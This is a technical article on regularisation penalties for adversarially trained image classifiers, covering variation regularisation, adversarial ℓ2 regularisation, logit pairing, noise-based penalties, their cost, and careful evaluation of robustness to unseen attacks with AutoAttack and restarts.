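JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that averages the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. The subscript τ means that the logits are divided by a temperature τ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Tack and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which doubles the logits, because adversarially trained networks tend to make unconfident predictions. They used λ = 1 in most experiments.

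They also tested which points to pair, keeping the augmentations and divergence fixed. Adversarial training without a penalty reached 55.18% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. Pairing the two attacked images raised this to 56.38%, pairing the two clean augmentations lowered it to 53.11%, and attacking only one image of the pair lowered it to 53.20%. Perhaps agreement between clean images is weak evidence of how the model behaves near them. These results don't necessarily count against penalties that compare a clean image with its own perturbed version, since the two images here also differ by a crop or a flip.

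Tack and colleagues also report some transfer to unseen attacks. Their penalty raised a TRADES network's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 29.58% to 48.32%. Most of their results come from the end of training, when an unpenalised network has already overfitted, so part of that gain may come from avoiding overfitting rather than from transfer between norms.

### Variation regularisation and adversarial ℓ2 regularisation

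VR and ALR penalise the distances that appear in the two transfer bounds, measured on the source set. For a single image, the VR penalty of Dai and colleagues (2022) is

$$r_{\text{VR}}(x)=\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|f(x')-f(x'')\|_2$$

The ALR penalty of Dai and colleagues (2025) fixes one of the points at the clean image:

$$r_{\text{ALR}}(x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$$

Both add their penalty to the full adversarial loss. VR can also be combined with TRADES, which gives one penalty on probabilities and one on logits.

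Finding the farthest point takes extra gradient steps, so the 2025 paper also tries two versions of ALR that replace the search with a random perturbation n:

$$r_{\text{noise}}(x)=\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2$$

Uniform regularisation draws each entry of the noise n from a uniform distribution between −σ and σ, and Gaussian regularisation draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise does not have to stay inside the source set. The paper's formulas give x′ itself as the random draw, which is presumably shorthand for the image plus noise.

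| Penalty | Points compared | How they are found | Distance | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing (2018) | Clean image and adversarial image | Maximise the loss | ℓ2 | Logits |
| TRADES (2019) | Clean image and perturbed image | Maximise the divergence | KL | Probabilities |
| Random corners (2020) | Opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball | Random | Squared ℓ2, plus smoothed Hamming | Outputs and hidden units |
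| Augmentation consistency (2021) | Two attacked augmentations | Maximise the loss on each | Jensen–Shannon | Probabilities |
| VR (2022) | Any two points in the source set | Maximise the distance | ℓ2 | Logits |
| ALR (2025) | Clean image and perturbed image | Maximise the distance | ℓ2 | Logits |
| Uniform or Gaussian noise (2025) | Clean image and noisy image | Random | ℓ2 | Logits |

### The highest loss and the largest distance

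Logit pairing and ALR can penalise very different points, even though their formulas look nearly identical. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the second class a logit of 0. The first class is correct and has a logit of 3 on the clean image, and perturbations in S(x) can move that logit anywhere between 1 and 9. Logit pairing uses the point with the highest loss, where the logit is 1, so it penalises a distance of 2. ALR uses the point whose logits are farthest from those of the clean image, where the first logit is 9, so it penalises a distance of 6.

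Logit pairing therefore never penalises a larger distance than the maximum that defines ALR. The logit changes it misses include any that make the network more confident in the correct answer. These changes are harmless under the source attack, but they show that the network is sensitive to some direction in the input. If the network is roughly linear around x, the opposite perturbation moves the logits just as far the other way, and a different attack may be able to use that perturbation.

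The search for the largest distance also needs no label, because the penalties of VR, ALR and TRADES do not depend on y. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer can therefore estimate the TRADES penalty on unlabelled images, and this also holds for VR and ALR. Logit pairing and augmentation consistency use the label indirectly, to find the adversarial images. The label-free search requires extra computation. It also cannot start at the clean image, where the distance is zero and, for TRADES, the gradient is too. Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random perturbation instead.

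### Logits, probabilities and features

Dai and colleagues (2025) describe ALR as similar in form to TRADES, but with Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence. This difference matters most for confident predictions. In the two-class example, if a perturbation lowers the first logit from 10 to 5, the probability of the first class falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the KL divergence is 0.006. If the logit instead falls from 2 to −3, the prediction flips and the KL divergence is 2.3. The ALR penalty is 5 in both cases.

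A small logit distance guarantees a small KL divergence. Write v for the change in the logits, f(x′) − f(x). Taylor's theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_q(v)\le\tfrac14\|v\|_2^2$$

where q is the vector of probabilities at some point on the line between the two sets of logits, and Var_q(v) is the variance of the entries of v when class k has probability q_k. The inequality holds because the variance is at most a quarter of the squared range of the entries, and the squared range is at most 2‖v‖². The converse fails, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make the logit distance as large as one likes.

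So ALR is the stricter penalty. This could help against unseen attacks, which may push the logits of an image the network classifies confidently further in a direction that TRADES left unpenalised. It could also waste some of the network's capacity on suppressing logit changes that never alter the predicted class.

Squaring the distance also matters, because the gradient of a squared distance shrinks as the distance does. A squared penalty therefore acts mainly on the images whose logits move most. The unsquared distance in VR and ALR has a gradient of constant size, so it keeps pushing small movements towards zero. Kannan and colleagues call their distance an L2 loss, which usually means the squared distance, as in the formula above. Zhang and colleagues, however, write logit pairing without the square.

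*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) builds on a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared distance between outputs at a randomly perturbed image and at the final adversarial image. It replaces the squared distance with two KL divergences, one in each direction, and weights one about twice as heavily as the other. A third KL term penalises differences between the adversarial and clean outputs. On CIFAR-10, the full method scored 57.46% under a ten-step PGD attack, 1.38 percentage points above its squared-distance predecessor. The attacks were ℓ∞ attacks of various sizes, so the result doesn't measure transfer to other norms.

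A penalty can also act on the features before the final layer instead of the logits. Dai and colleagues (2025) compared the two for ALR, using CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 attacks. With the penalty on logits and λ = 1, clean accuracy was 89.43% and union accuracy over ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor was 31.27%. With the penalty on features and λ = 5, both were lower, at 83.7% and 20.16%. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty strengths differ, and distances between features are on a different scale from distances between logits. But a different λ would have to raise both accuracies for the feature penalty to match the logit penalty.

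### How VR and ALR are related

For any network and any image, VR lies between one and two times ALR, as Dai and colleagues (2025) prove. The lower limit holds because S(x) contains the clean image. VR takes the maximum over all pairs of points, including every pair that ALR considers, so it cannot be smaller. The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{VR}}(x)&=\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|f(x')-f(x'')\|_2\\
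&\le\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\Big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2+\|f(x)-f(x'')\|_2\Big]\\
&=2\,r_{\text{ALR}}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because x′ and x″ vary independently, so each distance reaches the same maximum. Averaging over images gives ALR ≤ VR ≤ 2·ALR.

Both limits are attainable. An affine model f(x) = Wx + b has VR = 2·ALR when S(x) is a norm ball. If the perturbation δ moves the output farthest from f(x), then −δ moves it equally far in the opposite direction, so the two perturbed outputs are twice that distance apart. A single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(x, 0), has VR = ALR = ε at x = 0 with perturbations between −ε and ε. The clean output is 0 and the perturbed outputs fill the interval from 0 to ε, so the largest distance from the clean output and the largest distance between two perturbed outputs are both ε.

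The two never differ by more than a factor of two, so the choice between them depends mostly on computation and on setting λ. The factor still matters when comparing experiments. Dai and colleagues (2025) report results for VR with λ = 0.2 next to ALR with λ = 0.5. On any given network, 0.2 times VR is at most 0.4 times ALR, so the VR runs had the weaker penalty.

### Small perturbations and the Jacobian

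If perturbations are small enough, a network is close to linear around each image, and most of these penalties reduce to measurements of one matrix. The Jacobian J of f at x contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every input value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. For a small perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, ALR is then

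$$r_{\text{ALR}}(x)\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}(J)$$

where σ_max(J) is the largest singular value of J.

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so it measures an average instead of a maximum. If the entries of n are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then E[nnᵀ] = σ²I, and

$$\mathbb{E}\|Jn\|_2^2=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J\,nn^\top)=\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J)=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$$

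Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The derivation uses only the mean and covariance of the noise, so it applies to both uniform noise and the random corners used by Jin and Rinard.

| Penalty | Value for small perturbations |
|---|---|
| ALR, ℓ2 ball | ε σ_max(J) |
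| VR, ℓ2 ball | 2ε σ_max(J) |
| Squared Gaussian-noise distance, averaged | σ²‖J‖_F² |
| Squared uniform-noise distance, averaged | (σ²/3)‖J‖_F² |
| Random corners, output term, averaged | 4ε²‖J‖_F² |

The penalties are therefore closely related to Jacobian regularisation, which adds a norm of J to the loss directly. For a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact as long as the perturbation switches no unit on or off. Jin and Rinard's Hamming term discourages such switches, so it also makes the linear approximation more accurate.

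The table suggests why noise can stand in for optimisation. A CIFAR-10 Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values, one per logit, so

$$\sigma_{\max}(J)\le\|J\|_F\le\sqrt{10}\,\sigma_{\max}(J)$$

Reducing the Frobenius norm far enough must also reduce the largest singular value, and with it the ALR penalty, without any search for the worst direction. The 2025 penalties use the unsquared distance, but this changes little, because for Gaussian noise the average of ‖Jn‖₂ is always between 0.80 and 1 times σ‖J‖_F.

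Noise is much weaker than the worst perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, though, because it spreads over 3,072 dimensions and J maps nearly all of them to zero. Its root-mean-square effect on the logits is at most √(10/3072), or about 6%, of the worst perturbation's effect. The trainer can compensate by raising λ or by using much longer noise. To match ALR's value in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 at the same λ, σ would have to be between about 0.16 and 0.5. Even at σ = 0.16, the noise has a typical length of about 9, which is 18 times the radius of the ball.

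### When the noise is too large for this argument

The linear approximation applies to a small neighbourhood of the image, and the noise used by Dai and colleagues (2025) may have gone far outside it. They used σ = 2 for uniform noise and σ = 0.2 for Gaussian noise, without naming a unit. Their attack radii assume pixel values from 0 to 1. If σ is on the same scale, half of all uniform draws between −2 and 2 are larger in magnitude than the whole range from black to white. The uniform noise vector then has a typical ℓ2 length of 64, which is 128 times the radius of their ℓ2 ball, and the Jacobian at the clean image is almost useless for predicting the network's output that far away. If σ is instead in units of 1/255, the length is only 0.25 and the noise fits inside the ball.

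The reported results do not settle which unit σ is in. For Gaussian noise, the smaller unit is implausible. According to the linear estimate, it would make the penalty at least 200 times weaker than ALR at the same λ, yet Gaussian regularisation with λ = 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.08% to 86.89%, more than ALR did. For uniform noise, the larger unit is hard to believe. With λ = 5, training would have to keep the logits of a clean image very close to those of the same image under heavy noise, which is easiest if the logits are nearly constant. Yet the network classified 88.34% of clean images correctly. The two values of σ may be in different units.

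If the noise were large enough to hide the picture, the penalty would squeeze the logits instead of regularising the Jacobian. The network's output on the noisy image would depend little on the original image, so f(x + n) would be close to some fixed vector c for every image. The penalty would then be roughly ‖f(x) − c‖₂, which is the logit squeezing of Kannan and colleagues with a different centre. Dai and colleagues (2025) found that raising σ had much the same effect as raising λ. Both improved average and union accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images and on the source attack. The small-noise formula predicts this, since the penalty then depends only on the product of λ and σ, but logit squeezing could produce the same pattern.

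## Computing the penalty inside a norm ball

Dai and colleagues approximate the maxima in the VR and ALR penalties with PGD, maximising a distance between logits instead of the classification loss. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the gap depends on the starting point, step size and number of steps.

### One training step

Dai and colleagues (2022) call their method AT-VR, for adversarial training with variation regularisation. Each training step begins with two searches on the current network. In one, PGD looks for the point x_adv in S(x) with the highest classification loss. In the other, it looks for the two points x₁ and x₂ in S(x) whose logits are farthest apart. The trainer then computes

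$$L(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y)+\lambda\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2$$

for every image in the batch, averages the results, and takes a gradient step on the weights.

The searches change only the images, and the weight update then holds the three images fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the maximum has a single maximiser, because the gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights then equals the gradient computed with that maximiser held fixed. If the maximiser is missed, the update still pulls together the logits of the pair the search found, but a pair whose logits are further apart may go unpenalised.

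The two searches are independent, so they can run in either order. For ALR, the second search moves only one point and keeps the other fixed at the clean image.

### The search for two points

The search takes an image x, a radius ε, a number of steps n, a step size α and a network f. Π stands for projection back into the ball around x.

1. Draw two separate noise vectors u₁ and u₂, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε. Set x₁ = Π(x + u₁) and x₂ = Π(x + u₂).
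2. Compute v = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ and its gradients g₁ and g₂ with respect to x₁ and x₂.
3. Replace x₁ with Π(x₁ + α·step(g₁)) and x₂ with Π(x₂ + α·step(g₂)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run n times.
5. Compute v once more at the final points and return it.

The rules for the step and the projection depend on the norm. In the table, z is the point before projection.

| | ℓ∞ ball, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.5 |
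|---|---|---|
| step(g) | sign(g) | g / ‖g‖₂ |
| Π(z) | x + clip(z − x, −ε, ε) | x + (z − x) · min(1, ε/‖z − x‖₂) |
| Step size α | 2/255 | 0.075 |
| Steps n | 10 | 10 |

Dai and colleagues use the same settings for the adversarial example and for the pair. They train for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, which they divide by 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

Unlike the version above, the published listing adds α times the plain gradient, without taking the sign or rescaling. This is probably shorthand, since the step sizes are the usual ones for standard PGD, and the length of a plain gradient depends on the scale of the logits. The listing also leaves out a final clip that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

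### Why the two points must start apart

The chain rule gives the gradients of the distance v:

$$\nabla_{x_1}v=J(x_1)^\top\,\frac{f(x_1)-f(x_2)}{v},\qquad
\nabla_{x_2}v=-J(x_2)^\top\,\frac{f(x_1)-f(x_2)}{v}$$

J is the Jacobian of the logits, as before. The fraction is a unit vector pointing from one set of logits to the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the same point, its numerator and v are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. Software then returns either zero or an invalid number, depending on how the programmer writes the distance. Squaring the distance removes the division, but the gradient is still zero at that point, so the search cannot move.

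Any small separation between the two starting points fixes this, so the algorithm draws a separate noise vector for each. Using the same vector for both would fail in the same way as starting both at x. An ALR search needs only one noise vector because its other point is the clean image.

### A step by hand

For example, the linear network f(x) = Wx with W = diag(3, 1) triples its first input and leaves its second unchanged. The source set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the origin, and the random starts are x₁ = (0.02, −0.01) and x₂ = (−0.03, 0.04).

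The difference x₁ − x₂ is (0.05, −0.05), so the outputs differ by (0.15, −0.05) and

$$v=\sqrt{0.15^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.158$$

The Jacobian is W everywhere, which makes the gradient for x₁

$$\nabla_{x_1}v=\frac{W^\top(0.15,\,-0.05)}{0.158}=\frac{(0.45,\,-0.05)}{0.158}\approx(2.85,\,-0.32)$$

and the gradient for x₂ its negative. The signs are (+, −) for x₁ and (−, +) for x₂. With a step size of 0.1, the points move as follows:

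| Point | Start | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.12, −0.11) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| x₂ | (−0.03, 0.04) | (−0.13, 0.14) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

The points are now at opposite corners of the square. Their outputs differ by (0.6, −0.2), a distance of √0.40 ≈ 0.632. No pair in the ball has outputs farther apart, because neither input coordinate can differ by more than 0.2. A step along the plain gradient would have given an output distance of only 0.611, since the second coordinate has a small gradient and would have moved much less.

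### How the search falls short

With a different matrix, the search can miss the largest distance. If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the ball, starts and step size stay the same, the gradient for x₁ is (0.71, −0.71). Its signs are the same as before, so the points go to the same two corners, where the distance is 0.283. The other two corners, (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), are 0.849 apart in output, three times as far. More steps do not help, because the gradients at the first two corners still point out of the square. The search fails here because the two coordinates of x₁ − x₂ sum to zero at the start, and most other starts would find the larger distance. Running the search from several starts and keeping the best result would make such failures less likely, but would take proportionally more computation.

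Another problem in an ℓ2 ball is that the steps can be too small for a randomly started search to reach the maximum distance. Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image has a typical length of 16, so projection puts both starting points on the surface of the ball. If the network is linear with a single output, there is one best direction, and in so many dimensions a random start is almost at right angles to it. Each step of 0.075, followed by projection, moves the point a little way round the surface, and after ten steps the distance is about 89% of its maximum. A search that began very close to the clean image would reach the maximum in seven steps, because 7 × 0.075 is more than the radius.

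The shortfall grows with the radius if the step size stays the same. At radius 1, ten steps of 0.075 reach only 63% of the maximum. Doubling the radius doubles the true variation of a linear network, but the variation found by this search would grow by a factor of only 1.4. If Dai and colleagues kept the same step size at radius 1, this explains part of the suspiciously low slope of 1.14 that they fitted between the two ℓ2 balls.

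The ℓ∞ settings do not have this problem. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, and the ball is 16/255 wide, so every pixel value can cross it.

### Sources outside the norm balls

For StAdv, the search moves displacements instead of pixel values. A flow field φ assigns a displacement to every pixel, and φ(x) is the warped image. Dai and colleagues search for two flow fields at once:

$$\max_{\varphi_1,\varphi_2}\;\|f(\varphi_1(x))-f(\varphi_2(x))\|_2-\mu\big[\ell_{\text{flow}}(\varphi_1)+\ell_{\text{flow}}(\varphi_2)\big]$$

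The term ℓ_flow is StAdv's usual penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements, and μ is its weight. StAdv interpolates pixel values, so the gradient of the distance can pass back through the warp to the field. Like the points in a norm ball, the fields must start apart, because identical fields produce identical images.

Recolor works the same way, with two colour functions in place of the flow fields. After each step, the search also clips the functions so that no colour changes by more than the bound. Dai and colleagues use ten steps for both sources, with training bounds of 0.03 for StAdv and 0.04 for Recolor.

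ALR needs even less adaptation. Dai and colleagues (2025) keep each attack's own optimiser and replace its classification loss with the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. For attacks that don't use a norm ball, they set the step size to one eighth of the attack's bound.

A perceptual source set needs a different method. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021, defines the set with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by their activations in a neural network. It follows human judgements of similarity better than the ℓp norms do. The source set contains every image within LPIPS distance ε of x. There is no simple formula for projecting onto this set, so Dai and colleagues adapt the fast Lagrangian attack from perceptual adversarial training, which subtracts a charge for leaving the set. With d as the LPIPS distance, the objective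 is

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2-\mu\big[\max(0,\,d(x_1,x)-\varepsilon)+\max(0,\,d(x_2,x)-\varepsilon)\big]$$

Both points start at x plus a little Gaussian noise. At step i of n, the weight μ is 10^(i/n), so it rises to 10 by the end. The points can therefore move outside the set early on, but doing so is penalised more heavily later. The intended step length, η = ε·0.1^(i/n), shrinks to a tenth of ε by the last step.

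That length is in LPIPS units, but the gradient gives a direction in pixel space. To convert the length to pixel units, the algorithm makes a trial move of length 0.1 along the normalised gradient and divides the LPIPS distance covered by 0.1. This gives m, the LPIPS distance per unit of pixel distance in that direction. The real step has length η/m in pixel space, which is roughly η in LPIPS.

This procedure does not force the final points back inside the set. If moving outward increases the logit distance by more than 10 per unit of LPIPS, even the final weight is too low to prevent that movement. The search can then return a logit distance larger than any inside the source set, which PGD with projection cannot do.

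### What the penalty costs

Dai and colleagues report that AT-VR can take three times as long as adversarial training, and counting passes through the network gives the same ratio. A pass here is one forward and one backward computation for one image. Adversarial training with n steps needs n + 1 passes, n for the search and one for the update. VR adds 2n passes for its own search, because both points move at every step, and the update now involves three images instead of one. The total is n + 2n + 3 = 3(n + 1) passes, three times as many as adversarial training.

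The table applies the same counting method to other penalties, with a ten-step attack in every row. The counts exclude one forward pass that ALR needs for the clean logits.

| Penalty | Attack search | Penalty search | Update | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1.0 |
| VR, ten steps | 10 | 20 | 3 | 33 | 3.0 |
| ALR, ten steps | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 | 2.1 |
| VR, one step | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1.4 |
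| ALR, one step | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Random noise | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 1.2 |

Most of the extra computation comes from the search, so shortening it saves far more than switching from VR to ALR. Once the search is short, replacing it with random noise saves little. Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore use a ten-step attack with a one-step search for both VR and ALR.

The preprint gives two measured training times for the same ALR network, 17.17 hours in one table and 11.15 in another, compared with 8.68 and 8.35 hours for plain adversarial training. The ratios are 2.0 and 1.3, and the second matches the ratio expected from the pass count. Neither ratio cleanly measures the added computation, because the paper scales each time to the epoch at which the network performed best, so a network that peaks later appears slower to train.

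The fine-tuning times are better evidence because they cover a full ten epochs and are not scaled. In six comparisons on CIFAR-10, adding one-step ALR lengthened fine-tuning by 26% to 53%. Dai and colleagues call this "little overhead", which is fair compared with the overhead of full VR.

### Searching with a single step

One step keeps most of the benefit when the source is an ℓ2 ball. Dai and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks with one step for the attack and one for the variation search, and compared them with the ten-step versions. Union accuracy in the table covers the source attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, StAdv and Recolor.

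| Penalty | Steps in each search | Clean | Source | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 89.00 | 66.53 | 0.05 |
| None | 10 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 0.33 |
| VR, λ = 1 | 1 | 86.88 | 67.00 | 10.09 |
| VR, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 11.77 |

The one-step version kept about 85% of the gain in union accuracy and lost less clean accuracy. Training with this version of the penalty takes 6 passes per image, compared with 11 for ordinary ten-step adversarial training without it.

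The result may depend on the length of that step, and Dai and colleagues don't list a separate value for it. In the linear example with one output, a single step of 0.075 from a random start reaches 15% of the maximum distance, while a step of 0.5 reaches 71%. The same λ would therefore give penalties of very different strength depending on the step length.

With an ℓ∞ source, the one-step version did not work well. Dai and colleagues blame the attack rather than the penalty, because one-step ℓ∞ adversarial training (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM) performs poorly on its own. A network can learn to resist one large step while remaining weak against several small ones. The 2025 experiments support this explanation, since they kept the ten-step attack and shortened only the penalty search. Dai and colleagues report that, with an ℓ∞ source, one-step ALR at λ = 0.5 raised accuracy under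 StAdv from 6.34% to 19.50%.

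## Testing robustness to unseen attacks without overestimating it

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust. Penalties on changes in the output need especially careful testing, because training may lower the penalty either by making the outputs change less across the perturbation set or merely by making the points where they change hard for a gradient search to find.

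### How weak gradients produce false robustness

Small gradients alone do not stop PGD, because its steps use only the gradient's sign or direction. PGD fails when that direction is misleading. If the loss surface around an image has many small bumps, PGD climbs the nearest one and stays there, even if a much higher peak lies elsewhere in the perturbation ball.

Restarting from random points helps. If a share q of starting points leads to an adversarial example, then r independent starts find one with probability

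$$1-(1-q)^r$$

With q = 0.001, a single run almost always fails, but the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 10% over 100 runs and more than 99.99% over 10,000 runs.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST network trained to pair the logits of random clean images. They ran PGD from 10,000 starting points around individual test images. For some images, only rare starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong answer. In a similar test by Mądry and colleagues, restarts made little difference.

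### How stronger attacks overturned logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues reported in March 2018 that adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing penalty. The attacks were targeted, so the attacker had to force one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. They took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255, which is not enough to cross the ball's full width of 32/255.

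Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Under their own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images and the correct class on only 0.6%. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. The penalty increased the number of steps the attack needed, but accuracy still fell to roughly 0%, as it did on an undefended network.

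Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased networks. The released network also differed from the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. Mosbach and colleagues point out that it was trained with the pairing penalty but without the adversarial loss.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested logit pairing with and without adversarial training, along with logit squeezing. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under the default PGD attack, under PGD with more and larger steps, and under that stronger attack with restarts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets). Their adversarial training used half clean and half adversarial images, as Kannan and colleagues did.

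| Dataset | Training | Default | More, larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial + pairing | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 18.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + pairing | 21.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Pairing only (released network) | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
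| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial + pairing | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |

Under the default attack, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the released pairing network looked best on Tiny ImageNet, but both came last under the strongest attack. Adding pairing to adversarial training still gave a gain of 1.7 to 4.1 points. The gain disappeared when Mosbach and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, with changes between −2.3 and +0.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

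VR and ALR also keep the full adversarial loss, so they resemble the combinations that held up better, but both still need testing.

### AutoAttack and its gradient-free part

AutoAttack, the usual first check, combines four attacks. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while maximising cross-entropy. APGD-T targets one wrong class at a time, using a loss that does not change when all the logits shrink by the same factor, which matters when testing penalties that shrink logits. FAB-T searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes gradient-based attacks as "fast but brittle" and attacks that use only a model's scores or decisions as "fairly reliable but slow".

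Dai and colleagues (2022) published the accuracy after each attack in AutoAttack for two CIFAR-10 networks trained with VR, one with λ = 0.5 on an ℓ∞ source and one with λ = 1 on an ℓ2 source. AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, so each accuracy reflects all the attacks run up to that point.

| Source | Tested against | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
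|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.56 | 48.84 | 48.84 | 48.84 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 37.84 | 33.72 | 33.69 | 33.69 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2, 1 | 30.56 | 24.93 | 24.38 | 24.38 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 68.00 | 67.39 | 67.38 | 67.38 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | 18.23 | 14.73 | 13.43 | 13.43 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2, 1 | 44.16 | 41.67 | 40.74 | 40.74 |

Square, which does not use gradients, found no further adversarial examples in any of the six tests. If VR had merely hidden adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, Square should have found at least a few of them. Dai and colleagues conclude that VR does not obscure gradients, and the evidence for this is good for norm balls. Still, using APGD-CE alone would have overstated accuracy by up to 6.2 points.

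A gradient-free attack can fail too. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA left the logit-squeezing network on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts reduced it to 5.0%. Following an estimated gradient can lead an attack to the same small bumps in the loss as following an exact one.

The breakdown also leaves out StAdv, where VR makes its largest gain, because AutoAttack covers only norm balls. Dai and colleagues (2025) use all of AutoAttack for their main results, but only APGD-T and FAB-T to compare penalties. This probably makes little difference for VR. I would worry more about the noise penalties, which may work partly by squeezing the logits. In 2018, logit squeezing made networks look more robust to PGD than they were, although those networks had no adversarial training.

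### More steps and restarts

A network can also overfit to the exact attack used in training. Dai and colleagues (2022) used ten-step Recolor attacks to train a CIFAR-10 network without a penalty. Its accuracy was 86.62% under the same ten-step attack but only 39.11% when the attack used 100 steps.

A network trained with VR at λ = 1 kept 72.92% accuracy under the 100-step attack. The weak attack overstated the robustness of the unpenalised baseline, so using it for the comparison could have hidden most of the penalty's benefit. These results do not show that 100 steps are enough, so a tester should keep increasing the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

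### Attacks aimed at the penalty

Standard attacks don't take the penalty into account. An attacker who knows about the penalty can design an attack around it, for example by first pushing the logits as far as possible from those of the clean image and then maximising the classification loss from there. If the penalty acts on features, the attack can use the network's latent features instead, as *LAFEAT* does.

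Repeating the penalty's own search with more steps is also useful. Dai and colleagues (2025) train ALR with a one-step search, and a network might learn to keep its logits stable under that search while a ten-step search still changes them much more. If the largest logit distance found rises sharply with the number of steps, the network has been fitted to a weak search, as the Recolor network was fitted to a weak attack.

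### Loss as the radius grows

A larger ball of the same norm contains the smaller one, so the highest loss cannot fall as the radius grows. If the measured loss falls, the attack has missed the highest loss in the larger ball. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A higher measured accuracy means that the attack is too weak.

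Dai and colleagues (2022) used APGD to plot the gap between target and source loss for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of increasing radius. A stronger VR penalty gave a smaller gap across the range. Since a small gap does not guarantee a low loss, robust accuracy matters too. In their plots, the VR networks had higher robust accuracy than the unpenalised ones at large radii.

### What each summary number hides

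A network can have a respectable average accuracy across attacks even when at least one attack succeeds on almost every input. In Dai and colleagues (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks without a penalty averaged 44.25% over twelve attacks, but its union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack, was 0.10%. The two measures can also rank penalties differently. Gaussian noise regularisation gave an average of 49.33% and a union accuracy of 4.18%, while ALR gave a lower average (48.92%) but a higher union accuracy (5.94%).

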